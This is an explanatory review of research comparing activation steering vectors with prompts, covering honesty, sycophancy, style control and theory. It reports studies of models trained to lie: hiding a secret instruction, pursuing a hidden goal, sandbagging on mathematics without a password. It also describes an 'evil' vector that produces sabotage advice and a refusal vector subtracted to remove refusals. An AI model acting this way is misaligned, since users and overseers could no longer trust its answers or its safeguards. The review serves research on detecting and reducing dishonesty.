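*Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models*, a 2025 Anthropic paper by Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, is the broadest comparison of honesty methods. It uses five situations in which a Claude model lies. In one, Claude Sonnet 3.7 gives wrong answers to multiple-choice questions when the user seems to want the information for something harmful. In another, a model follows a secret instruction written in code and denies that it exists. The other three involve a hidden goal, a model that does badly at mathematics unless it sees a password, and questions from MASK.

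No method was allowed to use examples from the situation in which it would be tested. This rule matters because honesty is most valuable where nobody can check the answers, and a developer would have no labelled examples there.

The models were honest 27% of the time on average. Fine-tuning on general examples of honesty raised this to 52%, and adding an honesty prompt to the fine-tuned model raised it to 65%. Steering helped too, but less than simple prompting. Wang and colleagues found that adding an honesty prompt generally improved the results of their other methods, including steering.

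The researchers made the honesty vector from one contrastive pair, in which a model with a harmful system prompt either confesses to its instructions or denies them. They took the difference in activations at the last token in a middle layer and tried only a few coefficients between 1 and 2. They warn that steering might do better with more work, and that honesty might be harder to steer than other traits. The prompts had received more attention, and one of them contained 128 examples.

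Prompting made the model with the hidden goal honest only 10% of the time, compared with 36% for fine-tuning. But asking the same question four times with a good honesty prompt was about as likely to produce at least one honest answer as asking the fine-tuned model once.

Three of the five situations use models that the researchers had trained to lie, and those models may no longer believe the truth. If training has changed a model's belief, an honesty method that works perfectly will appear to fail. *Did you lie?*, by Cooney, Africa and Irving, found that trained liars often don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. The accompanying LessWrong post, *Did you lie*, surveyed seven families of these models and found only limited evidence of such a belief in most of them. The survey covered open-weight models, so it doesn't show that Wang and colleagues' Claude models have this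 problem. Wang and colleagues do acknowledge that their evidence for the password-locked model's beliefs is "not definitive".

### Where a vector beat the instruction

Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues (2026), in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation*, used open models from Chinese developers instead of models trained to lie. These models often give false answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests, but they sometimes answer correctly, so they evidently have the information.

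The researchers asked two Qwen3 models 90 questions, ten times each. Another model scored every reply from 0 to 100 for how accurate and complete it was. They call this an honesty score, though it measures truthfulness in Zou and colleagues' sense. They also counted the replies that contradicted at least one known fact:

| Method | Score, 32B | False replies, 32B | Score, 8B | False replies, 8B |
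|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.8 | 36.6% | 17.2 | 45.4% |
| Honesty system prompt | 52.3 | 35.2% | 19.8 | 36.2% |
| Control vector | 59.5 | 24.8% | 25.9 | 46.4% |
| Honesty fine-tuning | 52.0 | 32.9% | 40.2 | 37.0% |
| 16 examples in the prompt | 66.1 | 20.7% | 25.8 | 48.4% |

The vector scored higher than the system prompt in both models. In the 32B model, the vector cut the share of false replies by about a third, while the system prompt hardly changed that share. In the 8B model, the system prompt reduced false replies, but mostly by making the model refuse more often. Refusals rose from 17.6% to 35.4%. This resembles the "no comment" problem in TruthfulQA, except that here the system prompt caused it rather than the vector.

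Casademunt and colleagues tuned the two methods about equally. For each model, they chose the best of five system prompts and tried two kinds of vector at two depths and two strengths, using 10 separate questions. Strengths above 2 noticeably damaged the text. Adding random noise to the activations had very little effect, so the vector wasn't working simply by disrupting the censorship.

The examples were the model's own correct answers to TruthfulQA questions, but filling the prompt with random chat also made the answers noticeably more accurate. Casademunt and colleagues suspect that the censorship training has less effect once a conversation has several turns. If so, the examples make the model more truthful without teaching it anything about honesty.

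It isn't clear why steering beat an instruction here but lost to prompting in Wang and colleagues' tests. Better contrastive pairs don't seem to be the whole reason, because when Casademunt and colleagues tried Wang and colleagues' single pair, it raised the score about as much as their own vector did. The kind of dishonesty may matter more. A developer who trains a model to censor a subject probably wants it to do so even when the user asks for honesty, so such training may work better against a plain instruction than against other methods.

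For larger models, there is evidence only about prompting. Because of the models' size, Casademunt and colleagues didn't steer them. Sixteen examples in the prompt raised DeepSeek-R1's score from 15.3 to 76.9, MiniMax-M2.5's from 26.9 to 74.6, and Qwen3.5-397B's from 27.1 to 50.5.

### Flattery and invented facts

Subtracting a sycophancy vector can make a model less flattering, as it did in Raj's tests. But this doesn't always make the model more truthful, because a constant vector makes it less likely to agree with anything the user says, including true statements.

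Suppose that users are right in 70% of their claims. An unsteered model agrees with 97% of the true claims and 70% of the false ones. Following Bigelow and colleagues' account, let each unit of steering lower the log-odds of agreeing by 1:

| Units subtracted | Agrees with true claims | Agrees with false claims | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97% | 70% | 77% |
| 1 | 92% | 46% | 81% |
| 2 | 81% | 24% | 80% |
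| 3 | 62% | 10% | 70% |

In this invented example, a little steering removes more agreement with false claims than with true ones. With too much, the model contradicts users who are right and ends up less accurate than it was without the vector. If the model had started out agreeing with 97% of the false claims too, even one unit of steering would have lowered its accuracy from 69% to 67%. Someone choosing a coefficient for a sycophancy vector should therefore test it on true claims as well as false ones.

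You can instruct a model to agree only if a claim is correct. The model may not follow that instruction well, particularly when it is unsure of the facts, but a constant vector can't express the condition.

The earlier results for invented facts are mixed. Siu and colleagues' vectors reduced one kind of invention, but Raj's vector made the problem worse whether it was added or subtracted. When a model invents a reference, it may have no true one to give, and then the better answer is "I don't know". Neither result shows that a vector produces this answer more reliably than an instruction to give it.

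### Does an honesty vector contain the truth?

A vector made from honest and dishonest roles may not represent truth at all. In Casademunt and colleagues' pairs, one user message asks for accurate information and the other for inaccurate information, but both replies are identical, such as a statement that the blue whale is the largest mammal. Vogel's pairs for the honesty vector have the same design. The model computes much the same thing about the statement's truth on both sides, so subtraction removes most of that information. The remaining difference comes from the instruction, so it mostly concerns the role.

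Li and colleagues did the opposite. They kept the instruction out and changed the answer, so their directions compare true text with false text.

If role vectors mainly represent roles, a classifier trained on role pairs should detect when a model is playing a liar, but not false statements in general. Casademunt and colleagues found roughly this. They scored the classifier by AUROC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen false reply as more deceptive than a randomly chosen true one, so guessing would score 0.5.

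| Model | Role-played lies | TruthfulQA | Censored subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.82 | 0.53 | 0.56 |

The last column comes from only 10 questions. On the main set, after the researchers removed ambiguous replies, the classifiers sorted true from false replies with 71.3% and 82.7% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. So the directions carry some information about censored subjects, but how much depends heavily on which replies the test includes.

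Wang and colleagues got worse transfer in Claude Haiku 3.5. With the same kind of training pairs, their classifier scored 0.70 on role-played lies, or 0.82 when it used only the last token, compared with 0.96 in an earlier study of Llama 3.3 70B. It did poorly on the lies of the model with the hidden goal, and after poor early results on MASK as well, they stopped trying to read truth from the activations. Asking a model whether a transcript contained false statements gave an average AUROC of 0.82 across the five situations.

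Directions made from true and false answers may transfer better. Li and colleagues applied their TruthfulQA directions to three other tests without any adjustment. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, which contains real Google searches, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA, and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. These are modest gains in a single model from 2023, but they suggest that the directions captured more than popular misconceptions.

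A direction can also steer a model well on a subject where it works poorly as a classifier. Casademunt and colleagues made their control vector from the same role pairs as their classifiers, and it still made answers about censored subjects more accurate. Perhaps steering the model toward the role of an accurate source is enough, since a model that has the facts will tend to use them in that role. The wording of the role may also matter. Their vector and the vector made from a confession and a denial raised the overall score about equally, but only theirs reduced false claims on the 10 tuning questions.

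### The honesty-judgement puzzle

Neither description fits the earlier example, where Vogel's honesty vector changed how Mistral judged someone who asks how to avoid prison. The unsteered model answered that the person "may not have entirely honest intentions". With the vector added, the model said the person honestly wanted to learn how to avoid prison. With the vector subtracted, it answered no, because the person hadn't asked how to behave lawfully. The training prompts had only told the model to be honest or untruthful itself, and Vogel leaves the result as an open question on vgel.me.

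If the vector represents honesty in general, as suggested earlier, adding it makes the model treat whatever it describes, including the person asking, as more honest.

A simpler explanation is that the vector makes the word "honest" more likely. Vogel's question contains the word, so a small increase could be enough to change the verdict. At a coefficient of 3, the late-for-work reply included the phrase "an honest and honest way". An honest speaker has no particular reason to keep mentioning honesty, so the repetition suggests that the vector does promote the word.

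The vector might also work as intended. If Mistral represents the person as honest, a more honest Mistral would answer yes, and a dishonest one would lie and answer no. The unsteered reply leans towards no, which counts against this explanation, but one ambiguous question isn't enough to rule it out.

Two further questions would help to separate these explanations. One asks whether a person who wants to cheat an elderly relative has honest intentions. The other asks whether the person in Vogel's example intends to deceive anyone. The table shows what adding the vector should do in each case:

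| What the vector represents | Honest intentions of the cheat? | Intent to deceive in Vogel's example? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's own honesty | A firmer no | Whatever the model believes |
| Anyone's honesty | A push towards yes | A push towards no |
| The word "honest" | A push towards yes | Little change |

One of Wang and colleagues' results suggests that the problem isn't limited to Mistral. When they used a model steered towards honesty to decide whether transcripts contained lies, the average AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.54, barely better than guessing. The vector may have pushed every verdict towards "honest", bunching the scores together so that they no longer separated lies from true statements. General damage to the model could have had the same effect, and Wang and colleagues didn't investigate the cause. Either way, the result is a reason to leave out the honesty vector when using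 a model to judge whether other text is honest.

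## How do vectors and prompts compare for tone and style?

Tone and style are easier to control with a vector's coefficient than most things people ask of a model, because they vary by degree. A reply can be more or less formal, unlike a requirement such as having two sections, which is either met or not. Style also shows throughout a text. A formal letter differs from a casual one in its greeting, verbs, contractions and closing, so a vector added at every token can change the style of almost every sentence.

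Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025), in *Beyond Multiple Choice*, count the "style vectors" of Konen and colleagues (2024) among the methods that treat a property of text as a direction. Researchers still disagree about whether one direction is enough to capture a style. Xu and Sheng (2026), in *Controlling Chat Style in Language Models via Single-Direction Editing*, argue that it is, for styles ranging from emotional tone to sentence structure, and report good results on over a dozen models with little loss of ability. *DRESSing Up LLM* (2025) argues that a style is too intricate for one direction, and presents a method that edits a group of directions and adjusts their strength to the context.

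A single control vector may not suit a user who wants only part of a style. If a formality vector reduces contractions and also lengthens words, raising its strength, α, increases both effects. A user who wants short words and no contractions needs a separate vector for each trait, or one sentence in the prompt asking for both.

### Steering summaries

Braun and colleagues compared vectors and prompts on a practical task, writing summaries. They tried to control the topic, sentiment, readability and toxicity of summaries of chat conversations, news articles and scientific papers. They used 13 models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters.

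For most properties, the researchers made a difference-in-means vector from 100 pairs of texts. For readability, each pair was a simple and a sophisticated summary of the same invented article. They added the vector at middle to late layers, testing 11 strengths from −5 to 5. For prompting, they added a phrase to the request, such as "using simple and easy to understand language".

The table shows average results for the smallest Llama model on news articles. Sentiment runs from −1 to 1, and reading level is an estimated US school grade. "Towards" means more positive, simpler or closer to the chosen topic.

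| | Vector, −2 | Vector, −1 | Prompt away | Neutral prompt | Prompt towards | Vector, +1 | Vector, +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | −0.55 | −0.30 | −0.30 | −0.08 | 0.27 | 0.20 | 0.79 |
| Topic score | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| Reading level | 14.3 | 13.7 | 15.2 | 12.6 | 10.4 | 10.2 | 11.1 |

At a strength of 1, the vector did about as well as the prompt. At 2, it changed sentiment and topic much more than the prompt did. However, prompting for complex language raised the reading level more than the vector did at either strength, and doubling the vector's strength to simplify the language made the summaries slightly harder to read.

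The vector's advantage was mostly limited to small models. Both methods worked better in larger models, but prompting improved more, and the two ended up about level. As in AxBench, Braun and colleagues tried several strengths for each vector but only one wording for each prompt. They used fairly mild wording and didn't try asking for an "extremely optimistic" summary, so the 0.79 in the table is not a comparison with the strongest available prompt.

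Prompting had a negligible effect on the quality of the summaries. Vectors damaged quality substantially at strengths beyond 2 in either direction, though larger models tolerated strong steering better. As strength increased, the model began to invent facts that suited the requested tone before its text became repetitive. In one unsteered summary, the airline Finnair had faced criticism on social media and had to admit that it flew over Ukraine. With the sentiment vector at 1.5, the summary opened with the claim that Finnair "was praised for its efforts to reassure passengers".

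This happened more with sentiment than with readability, probably because a writer can usually explain the same facts in simpler words, but a cheerful summary of bad news has to leave something out or make something up. A user who steers the tone of a factual text should therefore check the facts as well as the fluency.

Using a prompt and a vector together gave the strongest control. In Gemma 3 12B, the combination moved average sentiment by about 0.5 in either direction at a strength of 0.5, while the vector alone needed a strength of about 1.5. At the same strength, the combination reduced quality more than the vector alone, but it needs less strength to get the same effect. Braun and colleagues conclude that a prompt with a moderate vector offers the best balance of control and quality. With Llama 3.2 3B, the neutral summary of an article on the American debt limit included the phrase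 "a global economic disaster". With the vector at 1 and a prompt for simple language, this became "a big economic problem", and the summary kept the main story.

Toxicity was the hardest property to add, presumably because developers train models to avoid it. In Llama 3.1 8B, the toxicity vector had no effect below a strength of 2, and above that it often produced loops of toxic words. Combining it with a prompt produced toxic summaries at lower strengths. The toxicity vector also made summaries more negative, but the sentiment vector did not make them noticeably more toxic.

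Braun and colleagues also tried not adding the vector at tokens whose activation was already further along the vector's direction than that of the average positive example. This reduced the damage but also weakened the effect.

### Imitating a voice

Prompts have a clearer advantage when the style belongs to a particular person or character. Bas and Novak compared their vectors for Llama 3.1 8B with a plain instruction that began "You are", followed by a description of the persona. The average trait scores, out of 100, were:

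| Kind of behaviour | Vector | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Stock characters, such as pirates | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can change a model's disposition but can't supply the knowledge it needs to impersonate someone. A prompt that names Marie Curie lets the model draw on everything it has learned about her.

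Vectors gave mixed results for surface habits. The vector for double spacing worked well, but the one for capital letters often did worse than the prompt. Across all trials, steered replies were much less coherent than prompted ones, with a coherence score of 49.3 compared with about 88.

### Between calm and storm

The literary experiment in *Activation Steering the Nan-Shan in Typhoon* (Wei, Cayley and colleagues, 2026) favours vectors much more strongly. It is part of an art installation in which Llama 3.2 3B endlessly continues Joseph Conrad's novella *Typhoon*. The generated story has to move from calm to storm and back in the same pattern as the original.

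The project's literary artist rated all 529 paragraphs of the novella on the Beaufort scale, which sailors use for wind, from 0 (calm) to 12 (hurricane). Wei and colleagues made the vector by subtracting the average activation for 117 stormy paragraphs from the average for 74 calm ones. Adding the vector calms the prose, and subtracting it makes the prose stormier. The vector isn't purely stylistic, because the ratings reflect both events and writing style.

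They searched all 28 layers at eight relative strengths from 0.05 to 0.5, a total of 224 settings. At each setting, the model continued five calm passages and five stormy ones, once in each steering direction, which produced 4,480 continuations. A linear predictor trained on the artist's ratings scored how stormy each continuation was, and a language model rated its coherence from 1 to 5.

The middle layers gave the most control at moderate to high strengths, but high strengths also damaged coherence the most. Wei and colleagues discarded settings with an average coherence of 2.5 or less. They kept eight of the rest, which together covered the range from calm to storm. These eight averaged 3.5 for coherence, compared with 4.91 for Conrad's own paragraphs.

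Making calm prose stormy was easier than making stormy prose calm. The paper doesn't explain why, but the model's instructions name the novella, *Typhoon*, and that title probably makes the model likely to describe bad weather from the start.

Wei and colleagues then compared three ways of following the novella's pattern. The first was a prompt that named the wind force for each new passage and gave a description of the sea and the prose style written for that one of the 13 levels. It specified "long, unhurried sentences" at force 0 and short fragments at force 12. The second, static steering, used whichever of the eight settings had come closest to the target level in the search. The third, adaptive steering, generated a continuation with all eight settings and kept the one that the predictor scored closest to the target.

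| Method | Rank correlation with the target | Average error (scale of 0 to 1) | Faulty passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with 13 levels | 0.36 | 0.25 | 44% |
| Static steering | 0.80 | 0.12 | 65% |
| Adaptive steering | 0.96 | 0.05 | 58% |

A rank correlation of 1 means that the passages were in exactly the intended order of storminess. The last column gives the percentage of faulty passages, meaning those that strayed from the story, became incoherent or sounded like a chat assistant. It covers only the runs with one new passage per paragraph of the novella. With no steering and no wind levels in the prompt, 50% were faulty.

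In one stretch where the target rose from force 3 to force 12, five prompted passages scored 0.80, 0.92, 0.59, 0.74 and 0.70. They described a storm too early and then hardly changed. The scores of the adaptive passages rose steadily from 0.25 to 1.00.

The score for adaptive steering is partly circular because the same predictor chose and graded the passages. But adaptive steering also beat prompting when the artist rated 156 generated passages in shuffled order without seeing the targets. His ratings correlated with the targets at 0.88 for adaptive steering and 0.29 for prompting.

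It is less clear how much of this advantage comes from the vector. Adaptive steering could choose among eight continuations, while prompting had one attempt. Letting the predictor choose among eight prompted passages would be a fairer test. Static steering also had only one attempt per passage and still did far better than the prompt, but Wei and colleagues had measured the effect of its settings beforehand. They didn't test and adjust the 13 descriptions in the same way.

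Rejecting faulty passages before choosing one reduced their number by half to two-thirds in the runs where the model could see the most earlier text. It also made the story follow the pattern less closely. In the runs with one passage per paragraph, the correlation fell from 0.96 to 0.79.

### How finely does wording control a model?

People usually ask for a degree of something with intensity words such as "slightly" and "very". Tabach (2026), in *Does Slightly Mean Somewhat?*, tested ten of these words in a task with numerical answers. Tabach told Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, that architects should spend "slightly more" time on innovation, "significantly more" time, and so on, then had it set the share of time they should spend. Tabach ran each version 30 times.

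The ten words produced only five different median answers. "Slightly", "marginally", "somewhat" and "mildly" all gave 50%. "Moderately" gave 45%, less than the supposedly weaker words, and the five strongest words gave between 60% and 70%. When Tabach specified an exact number instead, the model used it.

The starting point also mattered. When the prompt gave a current share of 0% or 5%, the results for weaker and stronger words differed by about 40 percentage points. At 75%, all ten words led to 80%. At 89%, the model raised the share a little for "slightly" but left it unchanged for "significantly", apparently because there was no room left for a significant increase.

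This study covers only one model, did not test it on prose, and did not compare it with people, who might also treat "slightly" and "mildly" as the same. Still, the results are a reason to doubt that ten adverbs will produce ten levels of formality, and to expect "more formal" to change a draft less when it is already formal.

Numbered levels seem to work better, at least for putting replies in order. Labroo, Sheth and colleagues (2026), in *Funny or Persuasive, but Not Both*, asked three models for five levels of a trait, from 0 to 4. GPT-4.1 compared the replies in pairs to rank them. The table gives the rank correlation between the requested and judged order when the models wrote arguments, first with one trait specified and then with another trait set to a random level:

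| Trait | Llama 3.2 11B | Gemma 3 12B | Qwen3 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formality alone | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Formality, with assertiveness also set | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Humour alone | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Humour, with persuasiveness also set | 0.54 | 0.83 | 0.88 |
| Clarity alone | −0.02 | 0.52 | 0.65 |
| Clarity, with politeness also set | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.63 |

When prompted for five levels of formality, two of the models produced text whose formality matched the requested order almost perfectly. Clarity was much harder to control, perhaps because models write clearly by default and are bad at writing unclearly on request. Adding a second trait usually made control worse, most of all in Llama.

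These results look far better than the 0.36 for prompting in the *Typhoon* experiment, but the tasks were very different. Labroo and colleagues collected separate replies to the same request. Wei and colleagues used a smaller model and 13 levels, and each passage continued the earlier ones, so a prompt for calm had to counteract several stormy paragraphs.

Replies can follow the requested order perfectly, with a correlation of 1, even if the steps between them are small or uneven. *From Words to Widgets for Controllable LLM Generation* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) measured the size of these steps in Qwen3-8B, using instructions such as "formality: 2/7". GPT-5-mini rated each reply from 1 to 7. Each one-point increase in the request raised the rating by an average of 0.32 points, compared with 1 point if the model had followed the scale perfectly. Going from 1/7 to 7/7 therefore raised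 the rating by about 1.9 points instead of 6.

They compared this with a method that gives a phrase in the prompt its own coefficient. For each possible next token y, the program computes the probabilities with and without the phrase and uses

log p(y without the phrase) + λ × [log p(y with it) − log p(y without it)]

At λ = 0 the phrase has no effect, and at λ = 1 it works like an ordinary prompt. If "in a formal tone" doubles the odds of "Dear" over "Hi", then λ = 3 multiplies them by eight. The method changes the output probabilities, not the activations, so it isn't a control vector. But it gives similar control over the strength of any phrase a user can write, and it doesn't need contrastive pairs.

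With this method, each step raised the rating by 0.61 on average, nearly twice as much as with numbers in the prompt. The effect levelled off at a λ of about 3.3. In a study with 12 people, those using sliders and other on-screen controls based on the method met an average of 3.61 of 4 target preferences, compared with 3.31 with prompting alone. For each token, the program has to run the model once for every adjustable phrase plus two more times, but it can do these runs in parallel.

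The comparison may understate how well numbers in a prompt can control a single trait, because Zhang and colleagues tested combinations of preferences. In Labroo and colleagues' tests, setting two traits at once reduced control. The automatic ratings also agreed only moderately with human ones.

A coefficient doesn't give even steps either. Braun and colleagues had GPT-5-mini rate summaries from 0 to 1 at each strength of their readability vector:

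| Strength | Simplicity | Faithfulness | Fluency |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.06 | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| −1 | 0.17 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| −0.5 | 0.41 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.98 |
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.45 |

Changing the steering strength from 0 to −0.5 lowered simplicity by 0.39, while changing it from 0 to 0.5 raised simplicity by only 0.14. The unsteered summaries were already simple, so there was little room to simplify them further. Beyond 0.5, more steering made the text worse without making it simpler.

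The user can correct for this because a coefficient can take any value. Linear interpolation between the measured points suggests strengths of about −0.94, −0.38 and 0 for summaries with simplicity scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Adverbs don't form a continuous scale, so a user who gets the same result from "slightly" and "somewhat" can't make a similarly fine adjustment.

### The same reply at three levels of formality

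The following invented replies illustrate the difference. A shop is writing to a customer, Sam Lee, whose parcel is late and should arrive on Friday.

| Level | By wording | By coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Low | "Be slightly formal": Hi Sam, sorry your parcel's late. It should be with you on Friday. | α = 1: Hello Sam, I'm sorry that your parcel is late. It should be with you on Friday. |
| Middle | "Be somewhat formal": Hi Sam, sorry your parcel is late. It should be with you on Friday. | α = 2: Dear Sam, We apologise for the delay to your parcel. It should arrive on Friday. |
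| High | "Be very formal": Dear Mr Lee, We apologise for the delay to your parcel, which we expect to arrive on Friday. | α = 3: Dear Sir, We regret to inform you of a delay in the delivery of the aforementioned parcel. |

The adverbs give two nearly identical replies and then a large jump. The coefficient gives steadier steps, but at α = 3 the reply no longer includes the parcel's arrival time.

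Both problems have simple remedies. For the middle level, the shop could replace "somewhat formal" with a description such as "Use 'Dear' with the customer's first name, write full sentences and avoid contractions." This works because a prompt can specify the parts of a style separately. The shop could also include an example reply at the right level.

With the vector, the shop could try α = 2.5, or keep α at 2 and add "always give the delivery date" to the prompt. If it needs only three fixed levels, three well-tested descriptions are less work than a vector. A vector makes more sense if customers or staff will adjust the tone with a slider, since nobody has to write and test a new description for every position.

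## What can and cannot be reproduced by wording alone?

A prompt can usually produce the same kind of behaviour as a control vector, but it almost never puts the model in exactly the same internal state. Whether wording "reproduces" a vector's effect therefore depends on what the prompt has to match. In Vogel's example of the employee who is late for work, there are four possibilities:

| What the prompt has to match | With the honesty vector at −1.5 |
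|---|---|
| The reply | The same words about a party that was really a work event |
| The behaviour | Any believable lie to the boss |
| The degree | A lie about as bold as that one |
| The internal state | The same activations at every token |

### The reply and the behaviour

A prompt can reproduce any single reply by including its text and asking the model to repeat it. This is rarely useful, since the user must already have the reply to write the prompt.

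On vgel.me, Vogel tried to reproduce the behaviour without the vector by putting the sentence from the negative half of the vector's pairs in front of the question: "Pretend you're an untruthful person making statements about the world." Mistral answered that it would tell its boss about a family emergency and say it had stayed up late working on important tasks. With the vector at −1.5, its excuse had been a work event. Both excuses are believable and present a night out as late work.

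This is only one exchange, but the result is unsurprising. The vector is the main direction in which the word "untruthful" changes the model's activations compared with the word "honest", so subtracting it roughly reproduces the word's effect. Anyone who makes a vector from contrasting instructions has therefore already written a prompt that does a similar job, and should try that prompt before searching for a coefficient. Some vectors have no matching instruction, such as the one Cao and colleagues took from a model trained on insecure code.

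The right prompt is also easier to find after seeing the steered output. Vogel asked Mistral for a story about an idol, and the unsteered model wrote about fans of a K-pop group. With the creativity vector, the idol became a figure worshipped by millions, with white-robed followers. A prompt asking for a religious idol would get a similar story, but the user would have to think of that idea first. A fairer test would be to ask the unsteered model for a "creative, unpredictable" story, but Vogel doesn't report that result.

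### The degree

Vogel sees control over degree as the main weakness of prompting. With the vector at −2, Mistral claimed that the sky was green and that it had a secret weapon in its pocket, and Vogel wonders how a prompt could produce this, short of capitalising some words. A prompt could ask for a lie so absurd that nobody would believe it. For the mild version at −0.3, it could ask the model to admit to staying out late but call the party a social gathering. Vogel didn't try such prompts, so the post doesn't show that wording can't reach these degrees. Wording does work less well when a user wants many small steps, as with Tabach's intensity words and the 13 written levels of storminess in the *Typhoon* experiment.

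A coefficient can also move activations outside the range of the prompts used to build the vector. Suppose the honest prompts average 10 along the honesty direction, the untruthful ones average 0, and a neutral prompt gives 6. The difference in means then has a length of 10. Adding it with α = −0.6 moves the neutral prompt to 0, the untruthful average. Adding it with α = −1.2 moves the neutral prompt to −6, lower than any of the original prompts.

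Another prompt might reach −6, such as one describing a person who can't say anything true. But the text often breaks down at such extremes. With Vogel's psychedelic vector, a TV show pitch began with a "kaleidoscope of colors" and ended in a long string of the letter "o". Much of the text that is hard to get by wording is therefore text few people would want.

### Why no prompt gives exactly the same activations

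Mishra and colleagues prove that steering almost always puts a model in a state that no prompt can produce. A prompt is a finite sequence of tokens, so one could in principle put all possible prompts in a numbered list. Each prompt produces one activation at a given layer and token. But activations are vectors of real numbers, and there are too many possible vectors to list this way. Prompts can therefore reach only some points in the space of activations, and the researchers call the rest "holes".

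A simplified example shows why steering almost surely produces an activation that no prompt can produce. Suppose that an activation is a single number and that prompts can only produce whole numbers. If the activation is 3 and the user adds 0.37, it becomes 3.37, which no prompt can produce. Adding exactly 2 would give 5, which a prompt can produce, but a number drawn at random from a continuous range has zero probability of being a whole number. In mathematics, "almost surely" means that such exceptions may exist but have zero probability.

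Real control vectors aren't random. They come from the same weights as the prompted activations, so the two might match for some systematic reason. Mishra and colleagues rule this out with three theorems:

- If the vector is random, the steered activation almost surely differs from every prompted one.
- The same is true if the vector is a difference in means, made from at least two prompts on each side.
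- If someone chooses a vector to force a match at one token, the activations almost surely differ at the next token.

The proofs all use the squared distance between a prompted activation and a steered one:

g(Θ) = ‖h (prompted) − h (steered)‖²

Θ stands for all the model's weights. If the model uses smooth functions inside its layers, g is analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. An analytic function is either zero everywhere or zero almost nowhere. For example, x² − 1 is zero at only two points on the number line. One setting of the weights that makes the two activations differ, however artificial, is therefore enough to show that they differ for almost all settings. Mishra and colleagues construct such settings, then use an earlier result by Nikolaou and colleagues to extend the conclusion from random starting weights to trained models.

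The theorems are also less striking because Nikolaou and colleagues proved that two different prompts almost surely produce different activations. "Be honest" and "Please be honest" therefore leave the model in different states, and if a match has to be exact, no prompt can reproduce the effect of another prompt either. To show that a vector does something unusual, researchers have to measure how far the states it produces are from those that prompts produce.

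The theorems don't establish how close prompted activations can come to steered ones. Prompts can be put in a numbered list, but so can fractions, and there is a fraction as close as you like to any real number. Prompted activations could likewise come as close as you like to steered ones without ever equalling them. Mishra and colleagues leave this question for future work.

Computers also round their numbers, which the theorems don't cover. If the smallest GPT-2 stores each of the 768 numbers in 16 bits, an activation has about 10³⁷⁰⁰ possible values. A vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens allows more prompts than that, about 10⁴⁷⁰⁰ of 1,000 tokens each, so counting alone can't rule out an exact match on a real machine. But in Mishra and colleagues' experiments, a version of Llama compressed to 4-bit numbers behaved much like the other models.

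### Looking for a matching prompt

Mishra and colleagues tested three small chat models of 0.5 to 1 billion parameters. In one experiment, they added an "evil" persona vector at the middle layer and asked ten questions, including how to advise someone who wants to get ahead quickly at work. Without the vector, Llama 3.2 1B recommended clear goals and a strong network. With it, the model advised against wasting time on mediocre people and recommended sabotaging anyone who got in the way.

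The researchers then used an algorithm that works out a prompt from its activations. It tries every token in the vocabulary at the first position, keeps the one that produces the matching activation, and moves on to the next position. It recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations, but when the activations were steered, it failed at the first token for every model and prompt. When the researchers made it choose the token with the nearest activation each time, it usually reconstructed the original question, even at high steering coefficients. The model then gave its ordinary answer.

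This test was too narrow to show much about prompting. The algorithm only considers prompts of the same length as the original, so it could never find the obvious alternative of putting "You are a ruthless person" before the question. The failure at the first token was close to inevitable, because no text comes before that token and a prompt can only change its activation by starting with a different word.

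A second experiment allowed longer prompts. The researchers subtracted a refusal vector, which made the models answer requests they would normally refuse. They then tried to get the same effect without the vector by filling the prompt with up to 64 requests, each followed by an answer from the steered model. If the examples worked the same way as the vector, adding more of them should have brought the activations closer to those of the steered model.

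With 32 or 64 examples, Llama refused much less often, which made its behaviour more like the steered model's. But its activations moved further from the steered model's as the number of examples grew, and were closest with no examples. In Qwen and Gemma, the distance barely changed and never came near zero.

The behaviour matched only loosely, because the researchers counted any reply without a standard refusal phrase as a success. With 64 examples, one of Llama's replies described "a social media program to promote a secure network", which the request had not asked for.

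The distances are also hard to interpret because a long prompt changes much more than the tendency to refuse. Suppose the vector moves an activation 10 units along the refusal direction, while the examples move it 8 units in that direction and 12 units perpendicular to it because of their subjects and format. The prompted activation is then √(2² + 12²), or about 12.2 units, from the steered one, compared with 10 units without any examples. The examples increase the total distance even though they produce 80% of the vector's movement along the refusal direction. Measuring movement along that direction separately would show whether this happened in Llama.

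The same text can come from different internal states. The clearest evidence is a smaller test in which Llama 3.2 1B copied a steered reply word for word from its prompt, but its activations still didn't match the steered ones. This is possible because many different activations can make the same token the most likely one.

The copying test also contradicts a caption in the paper that describes steered behaviour as "not exhibited by any real prompt". The theorems show this for the internal state but not for the behaviour, so they don't prove that users couldn't produce a harmful steered behaviour by prompting. Mishra and colleagues are still right to warn safety researchers that producing such a behaviour by steering doesn't prove that users could produce it by prompting.

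### How close can the two states be?

The closest match so far between a prompt and a steered state comes from Heyman and Vandeputte. They trained a replacement at every layer to copy a sycophancy prompt's activations, and the steered activations came closer to that prompt's than those of other prompts asking for the same trait did. In this case, then, the prompt that the replacement learned to copy produces activations very close to the steered state.

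This is consistent with the measurements by Mishra and colleagues, who added ordinary vectors at a single layer. Heyman and Vandeputte also found that steering a single layer moved its activations further from those produced by prompting. So how closely wording can match a vector's internal effect seems to depend on how the vector was made.

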